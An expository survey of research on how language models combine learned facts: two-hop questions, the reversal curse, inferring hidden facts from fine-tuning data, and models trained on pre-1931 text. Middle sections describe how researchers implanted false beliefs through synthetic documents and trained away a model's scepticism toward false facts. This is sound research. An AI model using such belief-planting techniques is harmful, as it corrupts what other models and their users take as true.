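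A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without looking up two facts. The training text may contain the answer itself, or the names at the start and end of the chain may occur together so often that the model can skip the one in between, called the bridge. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests three small models on 20 two-hop questions about familiar things. The models answered nearly all the single-hop questions correctly but only 11 or 12 of the 20 combined ones. A typical mistake was to stop at the bridge and give "Denmark" as the capital of Hamlet's country. Even the score of 11 or 12 may overstate how often the models combined facts, since one chain runs from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, and a model hardly needs France to connect the Eiffel Tower with Paris.

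### Invented facts and real ones

To rule out such shortcuts, Balesni and colleagues wrote 693 chains of two facts about invented people and cities, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and put the two facts in separate documents. For 450 of the chains, the fine-tuning data also included two-hop questions with answers, some with written steps and some without, to give the models a good chance to learn to combine facts. For the other 243, they included only the single facts and kept the two-hop questions for the test.

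The four models the researchers tested, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, learned the individual facts and could mostly combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance. The two models whose loss the researchers could measure gave the correct city no higher probability than a city from another chain.

Balesni and colleagues then trained the first facts into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second facts into higher ones, so that the facts were in the right order. Accuracy stayed at chance, so the order of the layers doesn't fully explain the failure. The researchers also added a term to the loss that rewarded the model for representing the bridge in its middle layers. The model learned to do this for the training questions but not for new ones.

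Llama 3 did answer some two-hop questions without written steps when both facts appeared in the same fine-tuning document, or when both were in the prompt among ten irrelevant chains. Success in the first case may not involve much deduction, because a document that names Russ and later Showing lets the model link the two directly.

The most informative experiment mixed an invented fact with a real one. For example, Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 that a fictitious person's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created that person's favourite language. No document could have linked the fictitious person to Martin Odersky, Scala's creator. The model knew over 99% of the invented facts and about 65% of the real ones, and it answered roughly 20% of the combined questions. If it had combined the facts whenever it knew both, it would have answered about 64% (0.99 × 0.65),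 so it made the deduction in about a third of the cases where it knew both facts.

That rate is low, but in those cases the answer followed from a fact in the fine-tuning documents and a fact from pretraining, and a different favourite language would have required a different answer. Both the process claim and the sensitivity claim are plausible here, even though the model wrote out no reasoning.

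### Why the second fact is the hard one

Oddly, a model can combine an invented fact with a real one but not with another invented one. Balesni and colleagues suspected that the trouble lies in the bridge, which has to be the output of the first lookup and the input of the second. In their explanation, training on separate documents teaches the model to produce "Hay" as an answer and to read "Hay" in a question, but not to look up a fact about "Hay" when it has only produced the name internally.

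Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on artificial facts and some of their two-hop combinations. Some facts appeared in those combinations, while others appeared only on their own. The model could answer new two-hop questions as long as the second fact had appeared in some combination during training, whether or not the first had. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, the model stayed near chance however long it trained.

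Zhang and colleagues examined the model's internal representations and found that the lower layers identified the bridge correctly in either case. To check this, they took the representation of a bridge from one question and inserted it into another question with the same bridge. Late in training, the model still answered correctly. When the model failed, it did so after identifying the bridge. When a model learns a single fact, its lower layers look up the fact and its upper layers only pass the result to the output. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to look up a fact too, and they have never learned to do this for a fact that has always appeared alone.

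This would explain the result with Scala. Pretraining text refers to Scala indirectly in many ways, so a model has had practice in using facts about it as a second step, whereas nobody had ever referred to Hay indirectly. The same explanation may also account for why storing the second facts in higher layers did not help, since the model had still learned them from a written name and not from an internal representation of one.

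Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with a closest friend and an enemy, and trained small models on them from scratch. For one group of people, the training text also contained two-hop statements, such as when someone's friend was born. With the best mixture of these statements, the model correctly answered 76% of two-hop questions about people in this group who did not appear in fine-tuning. For everyone else, the figure was about 1% under all nine mixtures, although the model could recall most of the single facts. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the model learned associations about particular people from the extra text, not a reusable way of combining facts. Even the 76% may overstate how much the model deduced, because a sentence saying when someone's friend was born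 comes close to stating the answer.

Friends and enemies always belonged to the same group as the person concerned, so this experiment could not separate the effect of exposure on the first fact from its effect on the second. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the effect on the second fact matters more.

Two other studies suggest that even the right training text may not be enough. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports that placing a fact where the second hop would normally come does not by itself let a model use it there. The model also needs to represent new facts the same way as the ones it has already learned to combine. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026), Zhang and Chen designed a network that answered such questions almost perfectly when they trained it to predict only the answers. When they trained it to predict every token, as developers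 do with language models, its accuracy rose and then declined, even though it could still recall both facts the whole time it was declining.

### How far the strongest models get

Most of these experiments used small models, and larger ones do considerably better with real facts. A new set of questions, written to exclude shortcuts, combines facts that no document is likely to mention together. For example, one question requires the model to name the element whose atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. Always giving the most common answer to a type of question would score under 5%. In January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions and 34% of the three-hop ones correctly with no written reasoning. Claude Opus 4 scored 31% and 7%, and GPT-4, a much older model, scored 9.7% and 3.9%. On four-hop questions, every model was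 at or near chance.

The best scores depended on listing the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60% and its three-hop score from 18% to 34%. The numbers contain no information about the problem, but they give the model more tokens over which to spread its computation. There is a small chance that the Gemini figures are too high, because Google doesn't let users switch off that model's reasoning, and some of the reasoning may have been hidden.

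Models combine two facts more easily when neither lookup depends on the other. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were right all 128 times when asked to add the atomic number of uranium to the age at which Euler died. A model can retrieve both numbers in the same layers at the same time, so only the addition has to come later.

Models with 8 billion weights, by contrast, have barely begun to show this ability. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained base models of up to that size on a trillion tokens or more. The test prompt gave the birth years of three people, matched three more people to them with statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asked when one of the second three was born. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Only the largest models of the standard design did clearly better, at about 50%, and they lost most of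 that advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements. The same models could retrieve a single stated birth year almost perfectly. Because the prompt contained all the facts, the task was if anything easier than combining facts from the weights. Allen-Zhu thinks larger models may well learn the skill, and recommends adding two-hop examples to pretraining early.

These findings can be reconciled, since a model can score high on famous facts and near zero on obscure ones. Web pages often describe elements, prizewinners and American states indirectly, so a model like Gemini has been trained on the kind of text that Karmim and colleagues left out for some of their fictitious people. Developers have released stronger models since January, and these probably score higher on famous facts.

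### What helps

Writing out the steps is the most effective remedy for two-hop questions, because it turns the bridge into a word that the model can read. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on invented categories. For example, the model might learn from one document that dogs are mammals and from another that mammals are warm-blooded, with made-up words in place of the real ones. They then rewarded it for reaching correct answers by writing out relevant facts from memory. On questions that needed both facts, it did about as well as a model with all the documents in its prompt. The habit also carried over to a second set of invented categories on which it had not practised reasoning.

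Strict reversals, where no chain of other facts leads to the answer, remained hard. When the model did succeed on the fictitious celebrities, it searched through the names it had learned. Asked to name a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it recalled what each person was known for (an architect, a hoverboard racer, a novelist) until it found one that fitted. Each check goes from name to description, the order the model learned, so it never has to reverse a fact. The method works passably with 120 names, provided the model recalls the right name and its description correctly, but it would work poorly for finding Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, where there are far more names to check.

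Other remedies change the training. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved the models' ability to reverse facts. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, scored about 80% on one reversal task, while Llama scored zero.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added trivially true sentences, such as "The name of Bob is Bob", to the usual training. Their proof is for a one-layer model, and a small table of weights illustrates the idea. If we ignore the words for husband and wife, each number in the table can be treated as the strength of the link from a name in the question to a name in the answer.

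| | Answer: Alice | Answer: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Question about Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Question about Bob | x | 1 |

The fact that Alice's husband is Bob requires the 1 at the top right. The trivial sentences require the 1s that link each name to itself. No document gives x, the link that a reversed question needs. Among the tables that fit the training text, gradient descent in this model favours the one with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure that is lower when the rows of a table repeat one another. Here the norm is

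√(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|)

which is about 2.24 at x = 0 and reaches its minimum of 2 at x = 1. The preference for a simple table therefore fills in the missing link. Without the trivial sentences, only the 1 at the top right is required, and the smallest norm leaves x at zero.

In a real model with a billion weights, the method raised accuracy on reversed questions about 100 invented couples from zero to about 50%. The sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" did not work, so Ma and colleagues had to write "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but 10% when they were three tokens long. The new sentences also tended to make the model answer "Bob" when asked for Bob's wife.

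### One fact or two entries

A person who understands that Alice is married to Bob presumably uses one piece of knowledge to answer questions about either of them. A model that passes a reversal test may do the same, or it may have stored the fact twice, once under each name.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, examined models trained to fill in blanks, which lets them learn from the words on both sides of the blank. On the fictitious celebrities, an older model called BERT scored 86.4% on reversed questions, and Google's Gemma 3 scored 45% with a similar method. Both scored zero if the blank never covered the name that answers the reversed question, so the models apparently had to be trained to produce that name. This also fits Ma and colleagues' results, since "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" trains a model to answer "Alice" to a question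 about a wife.

Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity for a fact and for its reverse. If the two shared a single entry, the activity should have been similar, but it was very different. A simple classifier also couldn't find a characteristic step from a fact to its reverse. In Gemma, that step looked no different from a step to an unrelated fact. The evidence favours two entries, though the researchers note that this kind of classifier could have missed a more complicated connection. They did not test the identity bridge. The model with the one-layer table also has two entries, since x is a separate number from the link it reverses, but it filled in the second without a document that stated it.

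If a model stores a fact as two entries, one for each direction, a change to one need not affect the other. Berglund and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers edited a fact inside a model in one direction and found that the other direction did not change. A model could then output "Alice has divorced Bob" and still name Alice when asked who Bob's wife is.

### Beliefs that are not closed under deduction

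A set of beliefs is closed under deduction if it includes everything that follows from its members. If we treat a language model's answers as its beliefs, they are not closed under even the shortest deductions. A model can state that A is B but fail to answer "A" when asked what B is. It can also state two facts and still get the conclusion that follows from them wrong.

One reply is that nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs. People who accept the axioms of arithmetic do not thereby believe every theorem, and someone may know that the bank shuts on public holidays and that Monday is one, yet still go to the bank on Monday. People also find it harder to recall a memorized sequence, such as the alphabet, backwards. A model's failure to draw a consequence therefore doesn't prove that it can't reason, any more than a person's failure does.

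The reply is more convincing for two-hop questions than for reversals. People often miss a connection between things they learned at different times but see it once both are in front of them, and the models behave much the same way. Few people could immediately answer "radon" to a question about Tesla's death, either. Reversal is different because the failure was total. Someone who has forgotten the name of a film's director will often recognize it in a list, but GPT-3 gave the right name no more probability than a wrong one. Berglund and colleagues know of no equally stark effect in people.

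Someone consulting a model cannot tell from its reply whether its training text lacked the evidence or the model failed to draw the conclusion. When a model cannot name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, nothing in the reply shows that the training text contains the answer. A historian or a doctor with a more obscure question would have no reason to suspect that the answer was there.

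## Fictional training documents that lead a model to a truth and to a falsehood

The deductions in the last section each combined two facts that together settled the answer. Historians and doctors more often have to draw a conclusion from many observations, none of which is enough alone. To find out whether models can do this, researchers write documents about invented cities, coins and chatbots, fine-tune a model on them, and ask it what they imply. Because the researchers wrote the documents, they know what the evidence supports. In some experiments the model infers a fact that appears in none of the documents, and in others it accepts a claim that is labeled false in every document.

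### A city known only by its distances

In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) asked whether a model could still infer a dangerous fact from hints elsewhere in its training text if a developer deleted every document that contained it. They used the identity of a city as a harmless substitute for the dangerous fact. They gave Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos code names such as "City 50337" and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 short exchanges for each city. Nearly every exchange gave the distance or compass direction between the coded city and a known city at least 2,000 km away.

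In principle, three distances are enough to identify a city. Each one places it somewhere on a circle around a known city. If the known city lies on the equator at longitude λ₀, the distance d to a place at latitude φ and longitude λ satisfies

cos(d/R) = cos φ cos(λ − λ₀)

where R is the radius of the Earth, 6,371 km. Quito (78.5° W) and Kampala (32.6° E) are close enough to the equator for the formula to work. Suppose that City 50337 is 9,400 km from Quito and 6,100 km from Kampala. Then

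cos φ cos(λ + 78.5°) = 0.095

cos φ cos(λ − 32.6°) = 0.576

The solution is λ = 3.2° E and cos φ = 0.66, so the city's latitude is 48.7° north or south. The southern point is in the sea south-west of the Cape of Good Hope, about 10,300 km from Sydney. If the third distance, to Sydney, is 16,900 km, the city must be at the northern point, which is about 70 km east of the centre of Paris.

Treutlein and colleagues added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance so that the model could not match it to a figure it had memorized. But they gave distances from each coded city to 500 known ones, so someone who averaged out the errors could still locate Paris to within roughly 10 km.

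The researchers then asked the model what City 50337 was, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. It named the correct city 56% of the time. It could also use the answer to choose a common local food from five options, giving the right one a probability of 57% when the wrong ones came from nearby countries. To check whether the model was simply biased toward answering "Paris", the researchers asked about the other coded cities, and it gave that answer less often.

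The model had some help. Every exchange began with a note that a GPS company had assigned ID numbers to real cities, so the model didn't have to guess that City 50337 was a real place. All five cities were also famous. In earlier trials with Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered "Istanbul", even when the researchers included distances to nearby Turkish cities. These distances were easily precise enough to distinguish Ankara from Istanbul, which is about 350 km away. This much evidence should have changed the answer, even though it is reasonable to start out thinking that a document is more likely to be about Istanbul.

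### Coins, functions and sums

The other four tasks had the same form, with different kinds of hidden fact:

| Task | What each document contains | What the model has to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | A distance or direction | The city behind a code name | Named the city 56% of the time |
| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How biased the coin is | Slightly better than guessing |
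| Functions | Outputs of named functions | The formula for each function | Correct for most of the simple functions |
| Mixture of functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of two unnamed functions | Which two functions | Poor, but better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether a sum of hidden 0s and 1s is odd or even | Each hidden value | Gave the correct values a probability of 80% |

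The coin task shows most clearly that a model can combine weak evidence. Some coins landed heads 70% of the time and others 80%. An ideal statistician would need 122 flips to identify a coin's type with 90% confidence, and each document contained only one flip. Asked to choose between 0.7 and 0.8, all the models leaned towards 0.8, but those trained on an 80% coin leaned further. Treutlein and colleagues could tell which coin a model had trained on from the strength of this preference alone in 22 of 24 cases with GPT-3.5 and 8 of 8 with GPT-4. The flips affected the models' answers, even though many of those answers were wrong.

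The models also exaggerated the bias, giving heads a probability of about 0.97 when predicting a flip of the 80% coin. This raises the loss, which is lowest when the predicted probability matches the frequency. For this coin, the average loss is 0.50 at a probability of 0.8 and 0.73 at 0.97, which is worse than the 0.69 from treating the coin as fair. Treutlein and colleagues don't know the cause, but suggest it might be an effect of the models' earlier post-training or some undisclosed feature of OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

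In the functions task, GPT-3.5 could write the formula for x + 883, which is unlikely to be common in its pretraining text. It could also work backwards from an output to the input, despite the reversal curse, perhaps because it had already learned how to invert simple functions. It never wrote the correct formula for x + 5, often answering x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, but it was right about x − 1 around 65% of the time. The researchers did not try GPT-4 on this task, but it did better than GPT-3.5 on the other four.

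Treutlein and colleagues think that the models inferred the hidden facts during fine-tuning, rather than remembering the individual documents and drawing the conclusion only when asked. To test this, they put up to 200 of the documents in GPT-3.5's prompt, again without letting it write out any reasoning. On the cities, coins and parities, it did no better than the baseline. If it could not draw the conclusion with the documents in its prompt, it probably could not do so by recalling them either. The comparison is not entirely fair, since fine-tuning used thousands of documents, but the model did hardly any better with 200 in the prompt than with 10.

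### A shift towards something the model already knows

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning on tasks like these often makes one simple change to a model. A model represents each token as a vector, a long list of numbers. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B with a small add-on that altered these vectors at a single layer. The add-on pushed them along nearly the same line whatever the text, even in a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. The researchers then trained a single fixed vector instead and added it wherever the code name appeared. The model identified the city at least as well as it had with the add-on.

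This suggests how a model identifies a city from distances. Gemma has already learned roughly how far Tokyo is from hundreds of other places. A change that makes the code name work like the word "Tokyo" lowers the loss on thousands of exchanges at once, and it also links the code name to everything else the model has learned about Tokyo. Memorizing the distances one by one would take far more changes. A reader on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, later commented that the result in *Connecting the Dots* was less surprising because the general solution is simpler than memorization and each training step can move the model towards it.

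The account is incomplete. The vector learned in training was very different from the one Wang and colleagues got by subtracting the model's representation of the code name from its representation of the real city, and it varied between training runs. More importantly, when they let fine-tuning change every layer, the model almost never gave the right answers about cities and functions. They think it probably overfitted, learning the training examples too specifically to answer other questions. The documents supported the same conclusion either way, but the model rarely reached it unless the researchers restricted which weights could change.

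Simple training can also change a model's behavior more than the documents justify. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained a model to give 19th-century names for birds. The model then behaved as if it came from the 19th century on other topics too. Old bird names are some evidence that a text is old, but the training examples gave no reason to answer every question that way.

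### From a chatbot's replies to its name

In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested whether models can infer a cause from its effects. They invented three chatbots: Pangolin, which always replies in German; Albatross, which says only "yes" or "no" and is always wrong; and Axolotl, which uses words that begin with vowels. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 300 questions and answers about each chatbot, none of which included a sample of its replies. They then gave the model a conversation in which its earlier replies fitted one of the descriptions, and asked for its name and how it behaves.

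GPT-4o became more likely to call itself Pangolin after a series of German replies. Otherwise, both models mostly failed to give the right name, though they were better at describing the behaviour. Replies full of words beginning with vowels were some evidence that the right name was Axolotl, but GPT-4o was less likely to call itself Axolotl after them than with no replies at all.

The descriptions had a clearer effect on later training. Imran and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o in stages on replies with more and more words that began with vowels. The version that had already learned about Axolotl adopted this pattern more strongly than one that had not.

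### One mechanism for sound and unsound conclusions

If training favours simple changes, it should favour them whether or not they lead to the truth. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalization or Hallucination?* by training five open models on documents about invented people. For some people, the documents gave both a city and a language, such as Paris and French. For others, including Raul, they gave only the city. The models correctly inferred that Raul speaks French. When the documents instead paired countries with programming languages, the models similarly tended to infer that Raul codes in Java.

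The researchers ranked ten candidate answers by the probability a model gave them, with 0 as the top rank, and recorded the average rank of the answer that fitted the pattern. For real pairs of cities and languages, the average was between 0.00 and 0.13. When they mismatched the pairs, so that people in Paris might speak Japanese, the average was 0.19 for Gemma 2, 1.18 for Llama 3, 2.10 for Mistral and 4.55 for Qwen 2. Random guessing would average 4.5, and a model that ranked the five languages first but in random order would average 2. Qwen therefore showed no sign of learning the false rule, and Mistral may have learned only what kind of answer to give. Gemma learned the false rule almost perfectly, from as few as four people per pair.

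Huang and colleagues trace both results to the preference for a small nuclear norm, which also explained how a model can fill in a reversed fact. A similar table of links shows how it works:

| | Paris | French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

The documents require all three 1s but give no value for x. The norm is again √(3 + x² + 2|1 − x|), which is lowest at x = 1, so training links Raul to French. Replacing "French" with "Java" changes none of the numbers. In the one-layer model that Huang and colleagues analyze, the link depends on the proportion of people for whom the documents give both facts, not on whether the facts are related.

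It is debatable whether the second conclusion is a mistake. Someone who had only these documents and knew of four people in a country who all code in Java might reasonably expect the fifth to do so too. The inference is poor because we know from elsewhere that living in a country does not determine which programming language a person uses. Under Carnap's requirement of total evidence, the model should take this into account. Pretraining had some influence, since the models learned the true rule more easily than the false ones, but several still learned the false ones.

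### Documents labelled as false

In that experiment, the documents gave some support to the false answer. Mayne and colleagues (2026), in *Negation Neglect*, instead trained models on documents that described a false claim, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran won an Olympic gold medal, and repeatedly warned that it was false. Across a set of such claims, the average rate of belief rose from 2.5% before fine-tuning to 88.6% afterwards. Without the warnings it rose to 92.4%, so the warnings prevented only about 4% of the increase.

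A model "believes" a claim, in the sense used here, if it answers as if the claim were true. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examined how deep such beliefs go. The researchers usually fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents about one false claim, such as that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The model used the claim when it wrote software for a smart oven. It mostly kept to such claims when a second model argued against them, or when the researchers told it that it had just learned something false and should reason from first principles. In a separate test with Qwen3-32B, letting the model reason for longer made almost no difference.

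Slocum and colleagues also tried several ways of telling the model that the documents were false:

- A sentence at the top of each document, explaining that someone had inserted it into the training data to make models believe something false, weakened belief only in outrageous claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For more plausible claims it had little or no effect.
- A longer correction that identified the false parts had much the same result.
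- So did a label describing the text as a fake document from "Makebelievistan".
- Training on conversations, with an instruction to pretend that the false information was true, prevented the belief altogether. The same instruction at the top of ordinary documents was less effective.

When the researchers asked the models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the warnings and recognized that the contents were false. But during training, they either did not use this ability or used it without any effect on what they learned.

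A negation inside the sentence is a different kind of warning, because the model then has to predict the words "did not win" instead of "won". In a small test of this, reported in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model on statements that a made-up name "is" or "is not" a certain famous person. The model relied more on the "is" statements when asked whom the name referred to, but made no such distinction when asked about details such as the country where the person had lived.

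### Why a warning has so little effect

The training loss may explain this. A typical document in Slocum and colleagues' experiments has about 500 tokens, and the warning takes up only a few of them. The warning's wording is nearly the same in every document, so the model soon learns to predict it. Most of the remaining loss comes from the false account of baking.

The model could get better at predicting that account by learning either that bakers use 450°F or that documents with this warning claim they do. Both predict the training documents equally well, because they lead to different answers only when someone asks about cakes without mentioning the warning, and no training document does that. So which one the model learns depends on which is easier to reach from its existing weights. The first only requires replacing one number with another, while the second requires attaching a condition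 to the claim. The model can therefore learn the first even though the documents support only the second.

This would also explain the exceptions. To learn that gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model would have to override much of physics, so attaching a condition to the claim may be the easier change. Slocum and colleagues found that the probability a model gave a false claim before fine-tuning was a good predictor of how firmly it believed the claim afterwards. They suggest that the instruction to pretend works because the model can attach what it learns to a role without changing its ordinary answers. This explanation is still a hypothesis, because nobody has tracked the two competing changes during training.

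The same process could therefore produce both the correct answer about City 50337 and the false one about Ed Sheeran. In each case, training makes a simple change to the model that helps it predict the documents. With the distances, the simplest such change also leads the model to the conclusion that the evidence supports.

### False claims in the prompt

Models handle false claims better when they read them in a prompt than when they are trained on them. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) put false facts in the prompt of a small model, Qwen3-8B. They counted the model as believing a fact if it acted on it without mentioning that the prompt was the source. On simple questions it did so only 9% of the time. It often went along with a claim while making clear where the claim came from, so the remaining answers were not all rejections. This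 is a reasonable way to treat an unsupported claim, but a model that has absorbed the claim into its weights can no longer do it.

Sutradhar and Roger also looked for signs of disbelief inside the model. They used a technique that translates its internal activity into words, and counted terms such as "false" and "incorrect". These terms appeared much more often when the original model was given a false fact in its prompt than when it was not. They were rare in a model fine-tuned on the fact.

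The researchers removed most of this caution with training. They fine-tuned the model on documents about many false facts, and each document began with a special tag stating its fact. The model learned to treat whatever was in the tag as something it already knew. When the researchers then put a new false fact in the tag, the model's belief in it rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and to 86% after training on 10,000.

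Even without such training, models make mistakes with unreliable information in context. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions along with the answer chosen by a predictor of stated accuracy. With four options, a predictor that is right 25% of the time is no better than chance and should have no influence. One that is right 0% of the time should make a model less likely to pick its answer. Both models moved towards the predictor's answer in both cases. They also moved further when the stated accuracy was 1% than when it was 5%.

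### Whether models learn which sources to trust

Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested whether a model can learn from the loss alone that some sources are more reliable than others. They replaced the names of about 4,000 famous people with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". Some training documents defined a string, and others contained questions and answers about the person it replaced. Each definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings. Definitions with the first tag always agreed with the answers, while those with the second never did. For example, a string defined as Socrates might belong to someone who, according to the answers, had lived in the UK.

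In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on new definitions with the same two tags, but without questions or answers. The model made more use of definitions with the reliable tag. The second stage did not reward this, so the first stage had changed how the model learned from new documents. Larger models showed a stronger effect. When the researchers made the reliable tag right only 95% of the time, the model followed it even in some cases where the answers contradicted it.

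The effect was small, however. When the researchers asked directly whom a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a new tag than on those with the reliable one. They could not explain this result, which disappeared when they combined the two stages. They also found no sign that the model checks the source when it answers, since a simple classifier could not tell from its internal activity which tag a definition had come with. If the model does discount unreliable sources, it probably does so while learning, by storing less of what they contain or storing it in a less accessible way.

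Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect with realistic sources by rewriting their documents to attribute the false claims to well-known people and institutions, to fictional ones, or to nobody. Belief in the claims was about the same in every version. Belief depended much more on whether the documents were consistent with one another and stated the claim clearly.

The two results are compatible. In the experiment with tags, the source always predicted whether a statement would help with other documents, and the model had thousands of examples to learn this from. The famous institutions in Slocum and colleagues' documents did not predict this, and 40,000 documents in agreement may have been so persuasive that the source could add little. Even so, if pretraining had taught Llama to rely heavily on reputable sources, replacing them with fictional ones would probably have had some effect.

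### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Whether a model's answers are conclusions from the written record depends on how the model learned during pretraining. These experiments used fine-tuning, so they are evidence about pretraining only if the two work in a similar way, and there are several reasons to be cautious about assuming this.

The fine-tuning documents are very uniform. Slocum and colleagues needed between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, all about the same claim, to establish a belief. Fine-tuning of this kind leaves marks that ordinary learning might not. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that the subject of the documents shows up in a model's internal activity, and Slocum and colleagues could detect the subject even while the model was reading unrelated web pages. Without precautions, their models also brought up the false claim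 when answering other questions, though mixing in ordinary web text reduced this.

A model may not really believe a planted fact. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that researchers cannot assume it does, since the model may be playing a role. The evidence from inside the models is mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish true statements from false ones, and it usually classed the planted claims as true. A stricter classifier, trained specifically to detect planted falsehoods, caught all but the most plausible ones. It relied partly on features that also respond to hypothetical scenarios, though it may only have been detecting the odd style of artificial documents.

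The most important difference may be that pretraining text discusses the same subject from many angles. Many texts present Hogwarts as a real school, but there are also reviews, biographies and encyclopedia articles that make sense only if it is fictional. Treating Hogwarts as real would make these harder to predict, so in this case training does favour keeping fiction separate. Sutradhar and Roger found that the original Qwen3-8B was good at telling real things from fictional ones, including Hogwarts, but largely lost this ability after fine-tuning on documents about a single false fact. The failure to learn from warnings may therefore matter most for claims that appear in the training text mainly alongside their denials, such as an obscure rumour that only fact-checkers have written about.

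Some evidence also suggests that the basic mechanisms do not depend on fine-tuning. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found a weak preference for reliable sources in a small model they trained from scratch on artificial data. They also cite Allen-Zhu and Li, who added a fixed string to the more useful training documents and found that the model then answered questions about those documents better. Huang and colleagues trained their one-layer model from scratch too. But these are all toy settings. Treutlein and colleagues point out that real pretraining text might make hidden facts harder to infer because so much of it is irrelevant, or easier because it is so varied. To find out, researchers would have to control what goes into pretraining and then ask the model for a conclusion that the text supports but does not contain.

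## Models trained only on old text and asked for later discoveries

One way to control pretraining is to use only documents written before a certain date, then ask the model for something that people worked out later. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed an ambitious version at a summit in New Delhi. Developers would train a model on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a report in *Nature*, Hassabis regards this as a test of general AI. If a model passed, it would be very hard to explain its answer as a repetition of its training text.

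A group of researchers has worked out a more formal procedure, called the Einstein Test. A committee of experts chooses a past breakthrough and collects the knowledge that preceded it. The testers describe the problems that scientists faced at the time, without pointing to clues whose importance is clear only in hindsight. The AI system may ask for experiments, and the testers supply the results if the equipment of the period could have produced them. The system passes if it reaches a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or a better one. The experiments done so far are much more modest than this test.

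### talkie, Machina Mirabilis and TypewriterLM

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They stopped at the end of 1930 because US copyright has expired on works up to that date. That cutoff is too late for Hassabis's question, since relativity was already in print, but they suggest testing the model on later inventions and discoveries, including Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers.

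To see how talkie reacts to the future, they gave it nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and measured its surprise:

surprise in bits per byte = −log₂ P(description) / length of the description in bytes

Surprise is the training loss measured in bits per byte of text, so a 100-byte description to which the model gives a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰ scores 1.2. Surprise rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. The rise shows that the model has less information about later decades, but it isn't a clean measure of foresight, because a description of a moon landing may score high for its vocabulary as well as for the event.

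Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin", a model of the same design, on recent web pages with the same amount of computation. The twin did better on standard tests. Removing questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models did about equally well on basic language and number tasks. The researchers suspect that most of the remaining gap comes from errors in scanned pages and different subject matter.

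The researchers also tested talkie on computer programming, which did not exist in 1930. They put a few Python programs in the prompt and asked for new ones. In one case the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet, and talkie wrote the decoding function by changing one character, a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, since people had been decoding such ciphers by shifting letters back long before 1930, and talkie would have had to apply that idea in an unfamiliar notation. However, in their chart they count a problem as solved if a model would get it right at least once in 100 attempts, so the correct edit could have been luck. All the correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to an example in the prompt.

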